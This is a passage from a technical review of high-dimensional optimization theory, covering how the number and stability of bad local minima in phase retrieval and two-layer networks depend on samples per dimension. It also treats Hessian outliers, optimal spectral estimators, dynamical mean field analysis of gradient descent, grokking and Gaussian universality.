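At $\alpha=6.5$, the bound on the complexity is about 0.007, which allows roughly $e^7$, or 1,100, minima in 1,000 dimensions. But the outlier equation gives a negative eigenvalue for every loss value in the band. Maillard and colleagues conclude that the minima disappear when the last of them become unstable, at some $\alpha$ below 7.49.

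That conclusion goes slightly beyond the calculation. The outlier equation tests only the most numerous points at each loss, so rarer points with a different law $\nu$ could still be true minima. Counting these minima would require adding the condition on the effective curvature to the count. For a fixed $\delta$, this condition is also linear in $\nu$, so adding it would require one more multiplier, but Maillard and colleagues use only the weaker condition.

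The thresholds depend on the loss and the overlap. They are generally larger for $a=0.1$ and $a=1$, but occur in the same order. At overlap 0.4 and $a=0.01$, the exponential growth rate of the number of stationary points, including saddles, becomes negative near $\alpha=4.55$. At overlap zero, it stays positive for every finite $\alpha$.

### Gradient descent in 512 dimensions

To test the predictions, Maillard and colleagues ran gradient descent on the full data set with $d=512$ and a step size of $2\times10^{-4}$. For each pair of $\alpha$ and starting overlap, they drew between 1,000 and 2,400 new data sets and starting points. A run succeeded if its final overlap with $\pm\theta^*$ exceeded 0.99.

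A plain simulation in 512 dimensions would be misleading. For some values of $\alpha$, the Hessian has a negative outlier pointing towards the signal early in training and loses it later. The starting overlap with the signal is of order $1/\sqrt d$, and in the limit of infinite dimension it cannot grow to a visible size before the outlier disappears. At $d = 512$, the starting overlap is about 0.04 and only has to grow by a factor of about 23, which takes little time because the growth is exponential. For the same reason, doubling the escape time requires squaring the dimension, to about 262,000.

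They therefore used a constrained burn-in from *The Role of the Time-Dependent Hessian in High-Dimensional Optimization* (2024). For the first 60,000 steps, they reset the overlap to its starting value $q_0$ after every step, so that $\theta$ could descend in every direction except towards the signal. They then removed the constraint and ran ordinary gradient descent for up to 108,000 more steps. The burn-in moves the success threshold to a considerably larger $\alpha$, closer to its value in high dimension.

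The minima that failed runs reached agreed closely with the predictions. At final overlaps near 0, 0.1 and 0.2, their average loss lay inside the predicted band and followed the loss of the most numerous minima. At $\alpha=3.5$ and $4.5$, the eigenvalues of the Hessian matched the predicted density, including its tails. The joint distribution of $h$ and $s$ looked identical to the prediction and was far from the Gaussian that a random $\theta$ would give. The only visible difference was in the distribution of curvature weights, where the simulations could not resolve a predicted singularity at zero.

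These comparisons are a demanding test because the theory has no parameters to fit. A physics calculation based on replica symmetry breaking, a standard alternative to the count, was less accurate for the same distributions, even qualitatively.

With random starting points, about half the runs succeed at the $\alpha$ where the most numerous minima become unstable. An earlier finite-size analysis of the same loss put this transition near 4.0. The transition is not sharp at $d=512$. Some runs at $\alpha=4.5$ still ended in bad minima, although in theory even the lowest of these are unstable above 4.39.

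The agreement is worse in two other cases. For $a=1$, the theory predicts that the most numerous minima become unstable at $\alpha=5.94$, while the transition in simulations falls between 4.15 and 5.20. The success rate changes gradually, and the more careful finite-size analysis gives about 5.55. For runs that start with a positive overlap, gradient descent succeeds at smaller $\alpha$ than predicted, and the gap widens as the overlap grows. Part of this gap arises because failed runs drift to a larger overlap before they stop. Plotting them at their average final overlap moves the measured boundary closer to the predicted one but doesn't close the gap.

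Maillard and colleagues attribute the rest to finite size and to their use of the expected number of minima. They expect a calculation for typical data sets to predict a transition at smaller $\alpha$. Another approximation works in the opposite direction. Their outlier equation treats the components of the samples orthogonal to $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ as free Gaussian vectors, but at a stationary point these components must also make the gradient vanish. Repeating the elimination with this constraint adds

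$$\frac{\mathbb E_\nu[w\,\ell'/(1+D\delta)]^2}{\delta\,\mathbb E_\nu[\ell'^2/(1+D\delta)]}$$

to the effective curvature. The term is zero by symmetry at overlap zero. At other overlaps it is generally positive, so it delays the instability and would widen the gap with the simulations.

The link between the landscape and the algorithm is also a conjecture. Gradient descent could stop at rare minima with large basins of attraction, and nobody knows how to compute these basins. Maillard and colleagues assume that the most numerous minima matter most, which would follow if the size of a basin did not depend on its loss. The scalar formulas are unproved, and their numerical solution becomes unreliable as the overlap approaches 1.

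### A sufficient condition for other smooth losses

For linear regression with a non-convex loss, Montanari and Saeed give an explicit form of their sufficient condition for rate trivialization, under which all minima in a region have nearly the same loss and the same error. The labels are $y=x\cdot\theta^*+\varepsilon$ with noise $\varepsilon$, the loss depends only on the residual, and its second derivative never exceeds $L$ in absolute value. Let

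$$k(\beta)=\mathbb E\left[\ell''(\beta Z-\varepsilon)\right],\qquad Z\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

At distance $\beta$ from $\theta^*$, the population risk increases with distance at the rate $\beta\,k(\beta)$, so a positive $k$ means that the risk always slopes back towards the truth. The theorem applies if

$$\alpha>\frac{9L^2}{k(\beta)^2}\,\log\frac{4e\,\beta^2L^2\alpha^2}{c^2}$$

for every $\beta$ between $c/2L$ and a chosen radius $B$. The small number $c$ excludes points where the root mean square slope is below $c$. Every minimum within distance $B$ then has the statistics that the proximal map predicts, provided the scalar equations for them have a single solution.

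Their example is the Tukey loss, which equals $\frac16\left(1-(1-t^2)^3\right)$ for residuals $t$ between $-1$ and 1 and is constant outside that range. Gross errors in the labels therefore have little effect on the fit, but the loss is non-convex. In the experiments, 98% of the labels have noise of about $\pm0.35$ and the rest have noise ten times larger. For $B=1$ and $c=0.1$, the smallest $k$ is 0.043 and the condition requires about 150,000 samples per dimension. This number grows roughly as the sixth power of $B$, because the loss is flat for large residuals and the population risk has almost no slope far from $\theta^*$.

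The simulations suggest that five samples per dimension are enough for bad local minima to disappear. Montanari and Saeed solved the scalar equations numerically and found that the lower edge of the Hessian's bulk reaches zero at $\alpha\approx5$. They conjecture that the exact threshold is the point where this happens. Above it, gradient descent from 30 random starting points on the same data reached the same minimum, while below it the runs ended in different places. With $d=500$, the predicted error and training loss matched the average of 100 runs for $\alpha>5$. Even in this range, the formula does not rule out minima far from $\theta^*$ with a much higher training loss.

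Tukey regression and phase retrieval lose their bad minima in different ways. In Tukey regression, the bulk moves away from zero as $\alpha$ increases past the threshold. In phase retrieval, the bulk at the bad minima keeps touching zero, and a single eigenvalue makes them unstable. The theorem does not cover phase retrieval, because the curvature of the normalised loss has no upper bound.

### Minima that more data cannot remove

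A bad local minimum of the population risk remains even with unlimited data. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) study such minima in two-layer networks with the ReLU activation $\max(t,0)$ in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. A teacher network with $M$ hidden units labels standard Gaussian features, and a student network with $K$ hidden units learns from these labels. Each network sums its hidden units without output weights, and the teacher's weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. The loss is the expected squared difference between the two outputs.

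The population risk depends only on the inner products among the weight vectors, so the equations for its stationary points do not contain the dimension $d$. When $K=M$, the bad minima fall into families that differ in how many student units point opposite to a teacher unit. Each family has its own loss value, and in simulations the final losses clustered at these values.

A reversed unit can be stable because the other units compensate for it. If $u$ is the teacher unit's input, then $\max(u,0)-\max(-u,0)=u$, so reversing the unit creates an error that is linear in the features. The other student units can each cancel a little of this error by turning slightly towards the same teacher vector. With 16 other units, about half of them active on a typical input, a shift of about one eighth each cancels the error on average. After this adjustment, the remaining error no longer pushes the reversed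 unit back.

Extra student units make the global minimum much easier to reach. Huang and colleagues ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starting points with $M=17$:

| Reversed units at the end | $K=17$ | $K=18$ | $K=19$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

In the same paper's comparison of optimizers, gradient descent gives 64% for $K=18$ and 77.5% for $K=19$, so the benefit of the second extra unit is uncertain, though the effect has the same direction in both sets of numbers.

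Huang and colleagues tested the mechanism by adding an inactive unit to a network at a bad minimum and perturbing all the weights slightly. The perturbation grew and the network escaped, whereas without the extra unit it stayed at the minimum. Minima with one reversed unit vanish once the student has one more unit than the teacher, but families with two or more reversed units persist in a modified form. These minima also trap online stochastic gradient descent with a vanishing step size, which sees a new sample at every step but follows the same equations.

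Widening the network does not always remove bad local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) gives a counterexample with two features and three teacher units at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student width of at least three, the loss has a bad local minimum with positive output weights on all units. The proof starts from a strict minimum at width three and extends it to larger widths by splitting one unit's output weight among several units with the same direction, which leaves the point a local minimum. This does not contradict the result of Huang and colleagues, which has orthogonal teacher vectors, because three vectors in a plane cannot all be orthogonal to each other.

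### Losses with kinks

If the loss is smooth and the population risk has no bad minima, the empirical risk also has none once there are enough samples. Wang and colleagues proved that the kinks in the phase retrieval loss $|h^2-s^2|$ can prevent this in any fixed dimension $d\ge4$. Besides the two solutions, the only stationary points of the population risk are a maximum at the origin and a sphere of saddles orthogonal to $\theta^*$ with radius 0.44. The maximum and the saddles all have a direction of negative curvature. In their proof, the bad minima of the empirical risk lie near the sphere of saddles.

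For example, the one-dimensional function $-t^2+c|t|$, where $c$ is the average of $n$ independent standard Gaussians, has expected value $-t^2$, so the origin is a maximum of the population version. When $c$ is positive, the origin is a local minimum, because $c|t|$ is larger than $t^2$ close to zero. The probability that $c$ is positive is one half for every $n$. More data typically makes $c$ smaller, which shrinks the basin. For $n=10{,}000$, a typical positive $c$ is 0.01, and the basin extends 0.005 to each side and is 0.000025 deep.

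In $d$ dimensions, these minima lie where the kinks of $d$ samples meet, so there are about $n^d$ candidates. A candidate lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the saddle sphere with probability of order $1/n$. There, the other samples contribute a random gradient with $d$ components of size $\sqrt n$. The $d$ kinks can balance this gradient only if it falls in a region of fixed size, which has probability of order $n^{-d/2}$. Multiplying the three factors gives an expected number of minima of order at least $n^{d/2-1}$. ChatGPT proposed searching in this thin shell around the saddles and helped to draft the proof.

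Wang and colleagues checked small cases by enumerating all candidate minima. With $d=4$ and $n$ from 12 to 64 samples, more than half of the data sets had a bad minimum, and the share barely changed with $n$. The theorem does not apply to the proportional limit, because it holds for fixed $d$, with no bound on how large $n$ must be. In related work, a smoothed version of the same loss had no bad minima.

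### Descent can succeed while bad minima remain

Gradient descent often finds the solution even when bad minima remain. In phase retrieval, it begins to succeed near $\alpha=4$, while the bound on the count stays positive up to 7.49. Between 4.39 and 7.49, the counted points are predicted to be saddles, so descent does not have to avoid them. Stable minima and successful descent coexist only in a narrower range, from the point where the most numerous minima become unstable to $\alpha=4.39$. In that range, some low-loss minima are still stable, but descent from a random start rarely ends in them.

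The minima in the other examples are real, but they differ in how many runs they trap. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues with $d=100$, a subgradient method with added noise started near the saddle sphere, where the theory places the bad minima. Its success rate rose sharply near four samples per dimension. Basins as small as those in the one-dimensional example are easy to miss. The minima of the ReLU networks trap far more runs, and 87% of the runs with $K=M=17$ failed to reach the global minimum. Counting minima does not distinguish these cases, because it does not measure the size of a basin or the chance that a path from a random start enters it.

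Removing all bad local minima also does not guarantee that gradient descent is fast. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves this for a family of tensor networks, models that build a large array of coefficients from smaller arrays. Under a minimal-norm condition on the parameters, the loss has no bad local minima for any target the model can represent. Without that condition, the loss still has no bad valleys. Yet for some of these targets, gradient descent cannot find the solution in polynomial time.

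## When does the Hessian lead gradient descent to the signal?

A random starting point in high dimension has almost no overlap with the hidden direction $\theta^*$. In phase retrieval, the average gradient there has no component along $\theta^*$ either, so gradient descent can find the signal only if the loss curves downwards in that direction. This requires the Hessian to have a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with $\theta^*$. The Hessian is a weighted sample covariance matrix, so it has such an eigenvector only if its weights put it past the BBP transition. The best possible weights give a benchmark against which to compare the Hessian's weights.

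### The best weights for the samples

A spectral estimator multiplies each sample by a function $T$ of its label and takes the top eigenvector of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T(y_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$$

as its estimate of $\theta^*$. For uncorrelated Gaussian features and a single-index model, this matrix has the form of a Hessian whose weights $D=T(y)$ depend only on the labels. Let $s=x\cdot\theta^*$ and let $\theta^*$ have length 1. An outlier at $z$ satisfies the bulk equation and the outlier equation together:

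$$z=\mathbb E\left[\frac{D}{1+D\delta}\right]-\frac1{\alpha\delta},\qquad z=\mathbb E\left[\frac{D\,s^2}{1+D\delta}\right].$$

Subtracting one from the other and writing $Y=-D\delta/(1+D\delta)$ gives $\mathbb E[Y(s^2-1)]=1/\alpha$. To the right of the bulk we also have $\mathbb E[Y^2]\le1/\alpha$, by the edge condition. Because $Y$ depends only on the label, we can replace $s^2-1$ by its average given the label, $W=\mathbb E[s^2\mid y]-1$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

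$$\frac1{\alpha^2}=\mathbb E[YW]^2\le\mathbb E[Y^2]\,\mathbb E[W^2]\le\frac{\mathbb E[W^2]}{\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha\ge\frac1{\mathbb E[W^2]} .$$

No choice of $T$ produces an informative outlier with fewer samples than this. In noiseless phase retrieval, $y=s^2$, so $W=s^2-1$ has variance 2 and the threshold is $\alpha=\frac12$. The bound is tight when $Y=W$, which gives $T(y)=1-1/y$ up to scale. With this function, the two equations give an outlier for every $\alpha$ above $\frac12$.

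The optimal weight is at most 1 for samples with large labels and strongly negative for labels near zero. A label near zero means that $\theta^*$ is almost orthogonal to $x_i$, which greatly narrows down its direction. Coarser labels raise the threshold. For example, if a detector records only whether $s^2$ is above its median, $W$ is $\pm0.857$ and the threshold is 1.36.

Marco Mondelli and Andrea Montanari established the optimal threshold for weak recovery with spectral methods in 2018. For phase retrieval, no estimator beats a random guess below $\frac12$ sample per dimension. For other link functions, the information-theoretic limit can be lower than the spectral threshold. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves weak recovery between the two, so they call the spectral threshold the algorithmic threshold. Recovering $\theta^*$ exactly takes more data. In phase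 retrieval, approximate message passing achieves exact recovery above 1.13 samples per dimension.

### Spectral estimators with correlated features

In *Spectral Estimators for Structured Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) derived the exact performance of spectral estimators for correlated Gaussian designs. They found that the same weight function is optimal for a broad set of designs and far outperforms earlier heuristics, including on designs from computational imaging and genetics.

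The coupled equations for correlated features show why the function does not change. Suppose $\theta^*$ points in a random direction relative to the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and scale $s$ to have variance 1. With $u=t/(z-at)$ for each eigenvalue $t$ of $\Sigma$, the two conditions become

$$\mathbb E[YW]=\frac{\langle t\rangle\langle u\rangle}{\alpha\,\langle tu\rangle},\qquad \mathbb E[Y^2]\le\frac{\langle u\rangle^2}{\alpha\,\langle u^2\rangle}.$$

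Applying Cauchy-Schwarz twice, once to the labels and once to the eigenvalues, gives

$$\alpha\;\ge\;\frac{\langle t\rangle^2}{\langle t^2\rangle}\cdot\frac1{\mathbb E[W^2]} .$$

The choice $Y=W$ is again optimal. It has mean zero, so $a=0$ and $u$ is proportional to $t$, and both inequalities become equalities. If half the variances are 1 and half are 10, the prefactor is 0.60 and the threshold for phase retrieval falls from 0.50 to 0.30. Correlations lower the threshold here because most of the variance of $s$ comes from the high-variance directions, which leaves effectively fewer dimensions to search.

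*Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models* (2026) treats designs whose distribution does not change under rotations. For these designs, the optimal spectral threshold depends on the design only through one ratio of cumulants of its spectral distribution. For independent Gaussian features, this threshold reduces to the known one.

### The Hessian at a random start

For the normalised phase retrieval loss $(h^2-s^2)^2/(a+s^2)$, where $h=x\cdot\theta$, the curvature weight is

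$$D=\frac{12h^2-4y}{a+y},\qquad y=s^2 .$$

At a random start, $h$ is independent of the label. The Hessian is therefore a spectral matrix with a noisy weight function determined by the loss, and large labels push it towards negative curvature. Bonnaire and colleagues find that the lowest eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its eigenvector overlaps with $\theta^*$, when $\alpha$ is above 1.13 for $a=1$ or above 2.16 for $a=0.1$. Both thresholds are well above the optimal $\frac12$.

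Adding neurons to the student brings the Hessian's sample weights closer to the optimal ones. *Overparametrization Bends the Landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2026) studies a student network that averages the squared projections of the input onto $p$ weight vectors. A teacher of the same form with $p^*$ vectors produces the labels. The student's weight vectors are random, and the loss is normalised as before. With one teacher neuron and a very wide student, the average of the squared projections is close to 1 for every sample, so each sample's weight is proportional to $(1-y)/(a+y)$, which depends only on the label. As $a$ goes to zero, this becomes $1/y-1$, the optimal weight with its sign reversed. The reversed sign only means that we look at the bottom of the spectrum instead of the top.

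The threshold in this limit is $p^*(a+1)/2$, which tends to the optimal $\frac12$ for one teacher neuron as $a\to0$. A wide student thus needs less data than the average of one neuron's Hessian over many random starts, which has weight $4(3-y)/(a+y)$ and threshold $(a+3)/2$.

| Constant $a$ in the loss | Threshold, one neuron | Threshold, very wide student | Squared overlap when the wide student's outlier appears |
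|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 0.29 |

In the last column, the outlier already has a squared overlap of $a/(a+5)$ with the signal when it leaves the bulk, whereas in an ordinary BBP transition the overlap grows continuously from zero. The transition is continuous if the bulk density falls to zero like a square root at its edge. If only a few samples have weights close to the minimum, the density can vanish exponentially fast there, which makes the transition discontinuous. For $a=1$, one neuron gives a continuous transition, while two neurons give a discontinuous one at about 1.02.

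A finite matrix rarely has eigenvalues in such a thin tail. Its lowest bulk eigenvalue lies about $1/\log d$ from the theoretical edge, compared with $d^{-2/3}$ for a square-root edge. In 1,000 dimensions, these distances are about 0.14 and 0.01, up to constants. The outlier can therefore be the lowest eigenvalue well before $\alpha$ reaches the predicted threshold, as simulations with a discontinuous transition show.

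Extra neurons do not always help, since the predicted threshold can rise slightly with the student's width near the point where the transition becomes discontinuous. Annesi and colleagues also estimated the $\alpha$ below which the outlier has no information left at finite size, and this estimate fell steadily with width. In preliminary runs of 20,000 gradient descent steps, the student began to beat a random guess at an $\alpha$ near the threshold at initialization. How width affects the Hessian later in training is still an open question.

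### Descent can lose the direction it started with

The Hessian changes as the loss falls, so a negative eigenvalue at the start does not guarantee that gradient descent finds the signal. Bonnaire and colleagues computed this change for the normalised loss by inserting the joint distribution of the predictions and the true projections at each time into the bulk and outlier equations.

For $a=1$ and $\alpha\approx5.05$, the outlier merges into the bulk at time 3, where time is the number of steps times the step size. The overlap with the signal takes a time of order $\log d$ to become visible, so in infinite dimension the outlier always disappears first. Descent then stalls at what physicists call threshold states, points of high loss where the bulk of the Hessian touches zero. It escapes only if the Hessian at these states has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector points toward the signal.

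| Samples per dimension needed | $a=1$ | $a=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informative outlier at a random start | 1.13 | 2.16 |
| Informative outlier at the threshold states | 6.55 | 4.65 |
| Success in simulations after a constrained start | about 5.5 | about 4.5 |

The loss that does better at initialization does worse at the threshold states, so the Hessian at initialization is a poor guide for choosing a loss. The second row is approximate because Bonnaire and colleagues sampled the threshold states numerically, by running descent with the overlap held at zero, and extrapolated from finite dimension. Their replica calculation gave 6.9 for $a=1$.

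In finite dimension, the early outlier can help gradient descent find the signal. In one run with $d=2048$ and $\alpha=3.1$, gradient descent used it to reach an overlap of about 0.4 before stalling. The Hessian there still had a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector pointed towards the signal, and the run went on to recover $-\theta^*$, although bad minima with zero overlap still existed at this $\alpha$. Between 256 and 8,192 dimensions, the $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate grew roughly with $\log d$, so a simulation at one size can greatly underestimate the $\alpha$ needed as $d\to\infty$.

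Starting gradient descent at the eigenvector of the initial Hessian with the lowest eigenvalue uses the Hessian's early information about the signal immediately. With $a=1$, runs started this way recovered the signal fully at about 2.14 samples per dimension or more. Between 1.13 and 2.14, they ended in minima that partially overlapped with the signal.

### Easy and hard directions

In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Andrea Montanari and Zihao Wang make this picture rigorous for a class of two-layer networks. The features are uncorrelated Gaussians and the labels follow a multi-index model. The network computes $\frac1m\sum_j a_j\sigma(x\cdot\theta_j+b_j)$, and gradient descent trains only the vectors $\theta_j$, starting from random unit vectors. Every step uses all $n$ samples, so the parameters and the Hessian depend on the same data.

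They first split the hidden directions into two groups. A direction is hard if the projection of the features onto it has mean zero whatever the label and the other hidden projections are. The remaining directions are easy. For example, suppose the label is $y=z_1+z_2+z_1z_2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two hidden projections. Swapping them flips the sign of $z_1-z_2$ but leaves the label and the sum $z_1+z_2$ unchanged, so the difference is a hard direction. The sum is easy, because large labels go with large sums. In phase retrieval the only hidden direction is hard, since projections $s$ and $-s$ give the same label.

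Averages of the form $\frac1n\sum_i T(y_i)x_i$ reveal an easy direction of a single-index model at any $\alpha>0$. Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks partly learn the easy directions in a constant number of steps, under conditions on the width, the step size and the activation. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the parameters are asymptotically orthogonal to every hard direction, and so is any estimate computed entry by entry from the whole sequence of parameters.

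### The first steps, exactly

The proof uses dynamical mean field theory. Physicists developed it for spin glasses around 1981, and Michael Celentano, Chen Cheng and Montanari made it rigorous for algorithms of this kind in 2021. The theory replaces the training run with two random processes, one for a typical sample and one for a typical coordinate of the parameter.

Take one neuron. As in one-pass training, each sample shifts its own projection $x_i\cdot\theta$ by an amount that does not shrink as $d$ grows. In the first step this shift is about $-\frac\eta\alpha\ell'_i$, where $\ell'_i$ is the slope of the loss in the projection. After $t$ steps the projection of a typical sample has the distribution of

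$$V(t)=W(t)-\frac\eta\alpha\sum_{r<t}R(t,r)\,\ell'_r .$$

Here $W$ is a Gaussian process whose covariances are the inner products $\theta(t)\cdot\theta(r)$, and $\ell'_r$ is the slope of the loss at step $r$. The number $R(t,r)$ measures how strongly a small push to the parameter at step $r$ still affects it at step $t$, so $R(1,0)=1$. The sum is a sample's effect on its own later predictions. For a convex loss, this effect becomes the shift $g\,\ell'$ in the proximal map after convergence.

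A coordinate of the parameter follows a similar equation, with Gaussian noise and a drift towards the matching coordinate of $\theta^*$. The noise at steps $t$ and $r$ has covariance $\mathbb E[\ell'_t\ell'_r]/\alpha$, which links the steps because they all reuse the same samples. The drift is proportional to the average response of the slope to the true projection $s$. In phase retrieval this average is zero by symmetry, so the parameter never turns towards $\theta^*$, although it does move and overfits the training data. All the unknowns in these equations are averages that one can compute step by step, and the amount of computation does not depend on $n$ or $d$.

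### The Hessian along the path

Gradient descent depends on the data matrix $X$ only through two products at each step $r$, $X\theta(r)$ and $X^\top\ell'(r)$. Given these products and the labels, the rest of $X$ remains Gaussian, so the argument for a fixed parameter still applies. The rank of the low-rank correction now depends on the numbers of steps, neurons and hidden directions.

It follows that the bulk of the Hessian after $t$ steps satisfies the same equation as at a fixed parameter. The only change is in the distribution of the weights, which now comes from $V(t)$. For a single hard direction the outlier equation also keeps its earlier form,

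$$z=\mathbb E\left[\frac{D_t\,s^2}{1+D_t\,\delta(z)}\right],$$

where $D_t$ is the weight of a typical sample at step $t$ and $s$ its projection onto the hard direction. The low-rank correction can create other outliers along the path or the easy directions. They do not interfere, because hard projections are uncorrelated with everything the algorithm has computed, and the determinant that locates the outliers splits into a hard factor and a remaining one.

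Their first theorem defines a threshold $\alpha^*(t)$ for each step $t$. Above it, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue below the bulk, and its eigenvector has a non-vanishing overlap with the hard directions; below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors does. A second theorem covers the limit $\alpha^*(\infty)$, taken after $n$ and $d$ go to infinity, and assumes that the process $V(t)$ converges. Both theorems require a loss and an activation with bounded derivatives, since otherwise the bulk may have no lower edge.

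When all hidden directions are hard, the outlier equation is the same as for a spectral estimator that weights each sample by a function of its label and independent noise. The early steps of gradient descent determine this function by overfitting, and the later steps act like a power iteration that finds the eigenvector. This process does not optimize the function for detecting the signal, so the threshold is generally above the optimal one.

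When the activation is quadratic near zero and the initial weights are tiny, the Hessian weights each sample in proportion to $\ell'(y,0)$, the slope of the loss at a prediction of zero. For phase retrieval with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for residuals up to 1 and linear beyond, this amounts to a spectral estimator with $T(y)=\min(y,1)$. Its threshold is about 2.1, roughly four times the optimum.

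For networks with more than one neuron, the theorems cover only very large widths, again taken after the limit in $d$. For a convex loss, the lowest eigenvalues then come from the diagonal blocks of the Hessian, up to an error of order $1/m$. The network's threshold is the smallest of its neurons' thresholds.

### From a fixed number of steps to log d steps

The theorems describe the Hessian after a fixed number of steps, but the overlap with a hard direction becomes visible only after a number of steps proportional to $\log d$. Montanari and Wang conjecture that descent over this longer time behaves as it would near a saddle with the Hessian they computed. Learning would then succeed if and only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\alpha^*(\infty)$. They support this with a heuristic argument and simulations but do not prove it.

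The simulations use noiseless phase retrieval and a single neuron with the Huber loss. One activation is GeLU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, and the other is $9(1-e^{-u^2/9})$, which is close to $u^2$ for small $u$. To predict the thresholds, Montanari and Wang solved the mean-field equations with 900,000 Monte Carlo samples and searched, for each step, for the $\alpha$ at which an outlier appears.

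| Samples per dimension | GeLU | Nearly quadratic activation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted threshold at the start | 4.35 | 2.0 |
| Predicted threshold after 10 steps | 5.85 | 3.2 |
| Predicted limit | 6.05 | 3.6 |
| Observed transition | about 6 | about 3.6 |

The limits are extrapolated from a polynomial fit in $1/t$ to the first steps. As with the normalised loss, the threshold rises during training, so overfitting makes the signal harder to see.

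Each observed transition comes from runs in 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 dimensions, with 60 independent runs at every point and at most 1,000 steps per run. A run succeeds if the absolute cosine between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$ reaches 0.5. The success rate jumps from near zero to near one around the predicted value. A GeLU neuron needs 12 times as many samples as the algorithmic threshold of $\frac12$. It succeeds with about a fifth as many samples if it starts from the optimal spectral estimate, so most of the gap comes from the random start.

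Simulations match the predicted limit much more closely for GeLU than for the normalised loss, where runs from a random start succeed far below it. This is likely because the GeLU threshold rises only from 4.35 to 6.05 during training, while the threshold for the normalised loss rises from 1.13 to 6.55 for $a=1$, so early information about the signal makes less difference for GeLU. Montanari and Wang still expect some successes below the limit in moderate dimension.

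Networks of moderate width, which the theorems do not cover, learned from less data. With five GeLU neurons, the transition was near 3.5. When the width grew in proportion to the dimension, at one neuron per 100 dimensions, the transition shifted to a slightly higher value.

### Why test error can fall long after training error

In grokking, a model fits its training data without generalizing, and its test error falls much later. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for networks trained on small algorithmic data sets. The two stages of descent produce the same pattern. In a fixed number of steps, the neuron overfits and learns nothing about the hard direction. Meanwhile, its overlap with the signal grows exponentially from a tiny value, and the test error drops once the overlap becomes large.

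Montanari and Wang show this in a single run with a GeLU neuron, $d=5000$ and $\alpha=17.5$, almost three times the threshold. The training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Around step 80 the neuron turned towards $\theta^*$, the gap between the two losses closed, and both levelled off near 0.6. Neither loss can reach zero, because one GeLU neuron cannot represent $s^2$ for both signs of $s$.

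The theory also predicts that the delay shortens with more data, because just above the threshold the informative eigenvalue is barely separated from the bulk and growth is slow. In a second set of runs with $d=5000$, the neuron learned nothing at $\alpha=5$. It turned towards the signal after about 300 steps at $\alpha=10$ and after about 100 steps at $\alpha=15$. The overlap starts near $1/\sqrt{5000}=0.014$, so these delays correspond to growth of roughly 1.4% and 4% per step. At $\alpha=50$ learning was fast, and the gap between training and test loss was negligible because that much data leaves little room for overfitting.

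The nearly quadratic activation and the ReLU gave the same two-stage curves. The explanation does not depend on weight decay or any other regularizer, and it links the delay to the lowest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can be measured. It applies to Gaussian features and hard directions as defined above. Montanari and Wang did not test it on the algorithmic tasks where Power and colleagues first saw the effect.

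## Do the predictions hold for real data and deep networks?

Most formulas so far assume Gaussian features, but real pixel intensities are bounded, and a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many inputs. The formulas often still hold because we can replace many kinds of features with Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance without changing the limiting error or spectrum. This property is called Gaussian universality.

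Random features are the best-understood example. Draw a vector $g$ of $d_0$ standard Gaussian inputs and pass it through a layer with fixed random weights $F$, so that the $d$ features are $x=\sigma(F^\top g)$. Training fits only the final linear layer. Hu and Lu (2020), in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, proved that the training and test errors have the same limits as with the features

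$$\tilde x = \mu_0\mathbf 1+\mu_1F^\top g+\mu_2z ,$$

where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. For a standard Gaussian $G$, the constants are $\mu_0=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)]$, $\mu_1=\mathbb E[G\sigma(G)]$ and $\mu_2^2=\mathbb E[\sigma(G)^2]-\mu_0^2-\mu_1^2$. The non-linear layer therefore acts like a linear layer plus noise. For the ReLU, the constants are 0.40, 0.50 and 0.30, so the linear part carries 73% of each feature's variance and the rest behaves like noise.

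For fixed weights, the substitute features have covariance $\mu_1^2F^\top F+\mu_2^2I$, and the equations for correlated features apply. If the weights have variance $1/d_0$ and there are as many features as input dimensions, the eigenvalues of $F^\top F$ fill the interval from 0 to 4. The bulk of the ReLU feature variances then runs from 0.09 to 1.09.

The theorem assumes that $n$, $d$ and $d_0$ grow in proportion and that the labels depend on one projection of $g$. It also assumes a smooth convex loss, a strongly convex penalty, and an odd activation function with three bounded derivatives. Tanh meets the activation condition and ReLU does not, but Hu and Lu's simulations agreed with the theorem's prediction for both. With 200 inputs and 600 samples, the errors of the two models were already very close.

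### Why Gaussian substitutes work

Hu and Lu replace the samples one at a time. Adding sample $i$ to a fit changes the minimum risk by an amount that depends on the label, the projection $x_i\cdot\hat\theta_{-i}$ onto the parameter fitted without it, and a quadratic form in $x_i$. The quadratic form concentrates near a value fixed by the covariance, so the swap has little effect on the minimum risk if the projection is nearly Gaussian, jointly with the quantity that determines the label.

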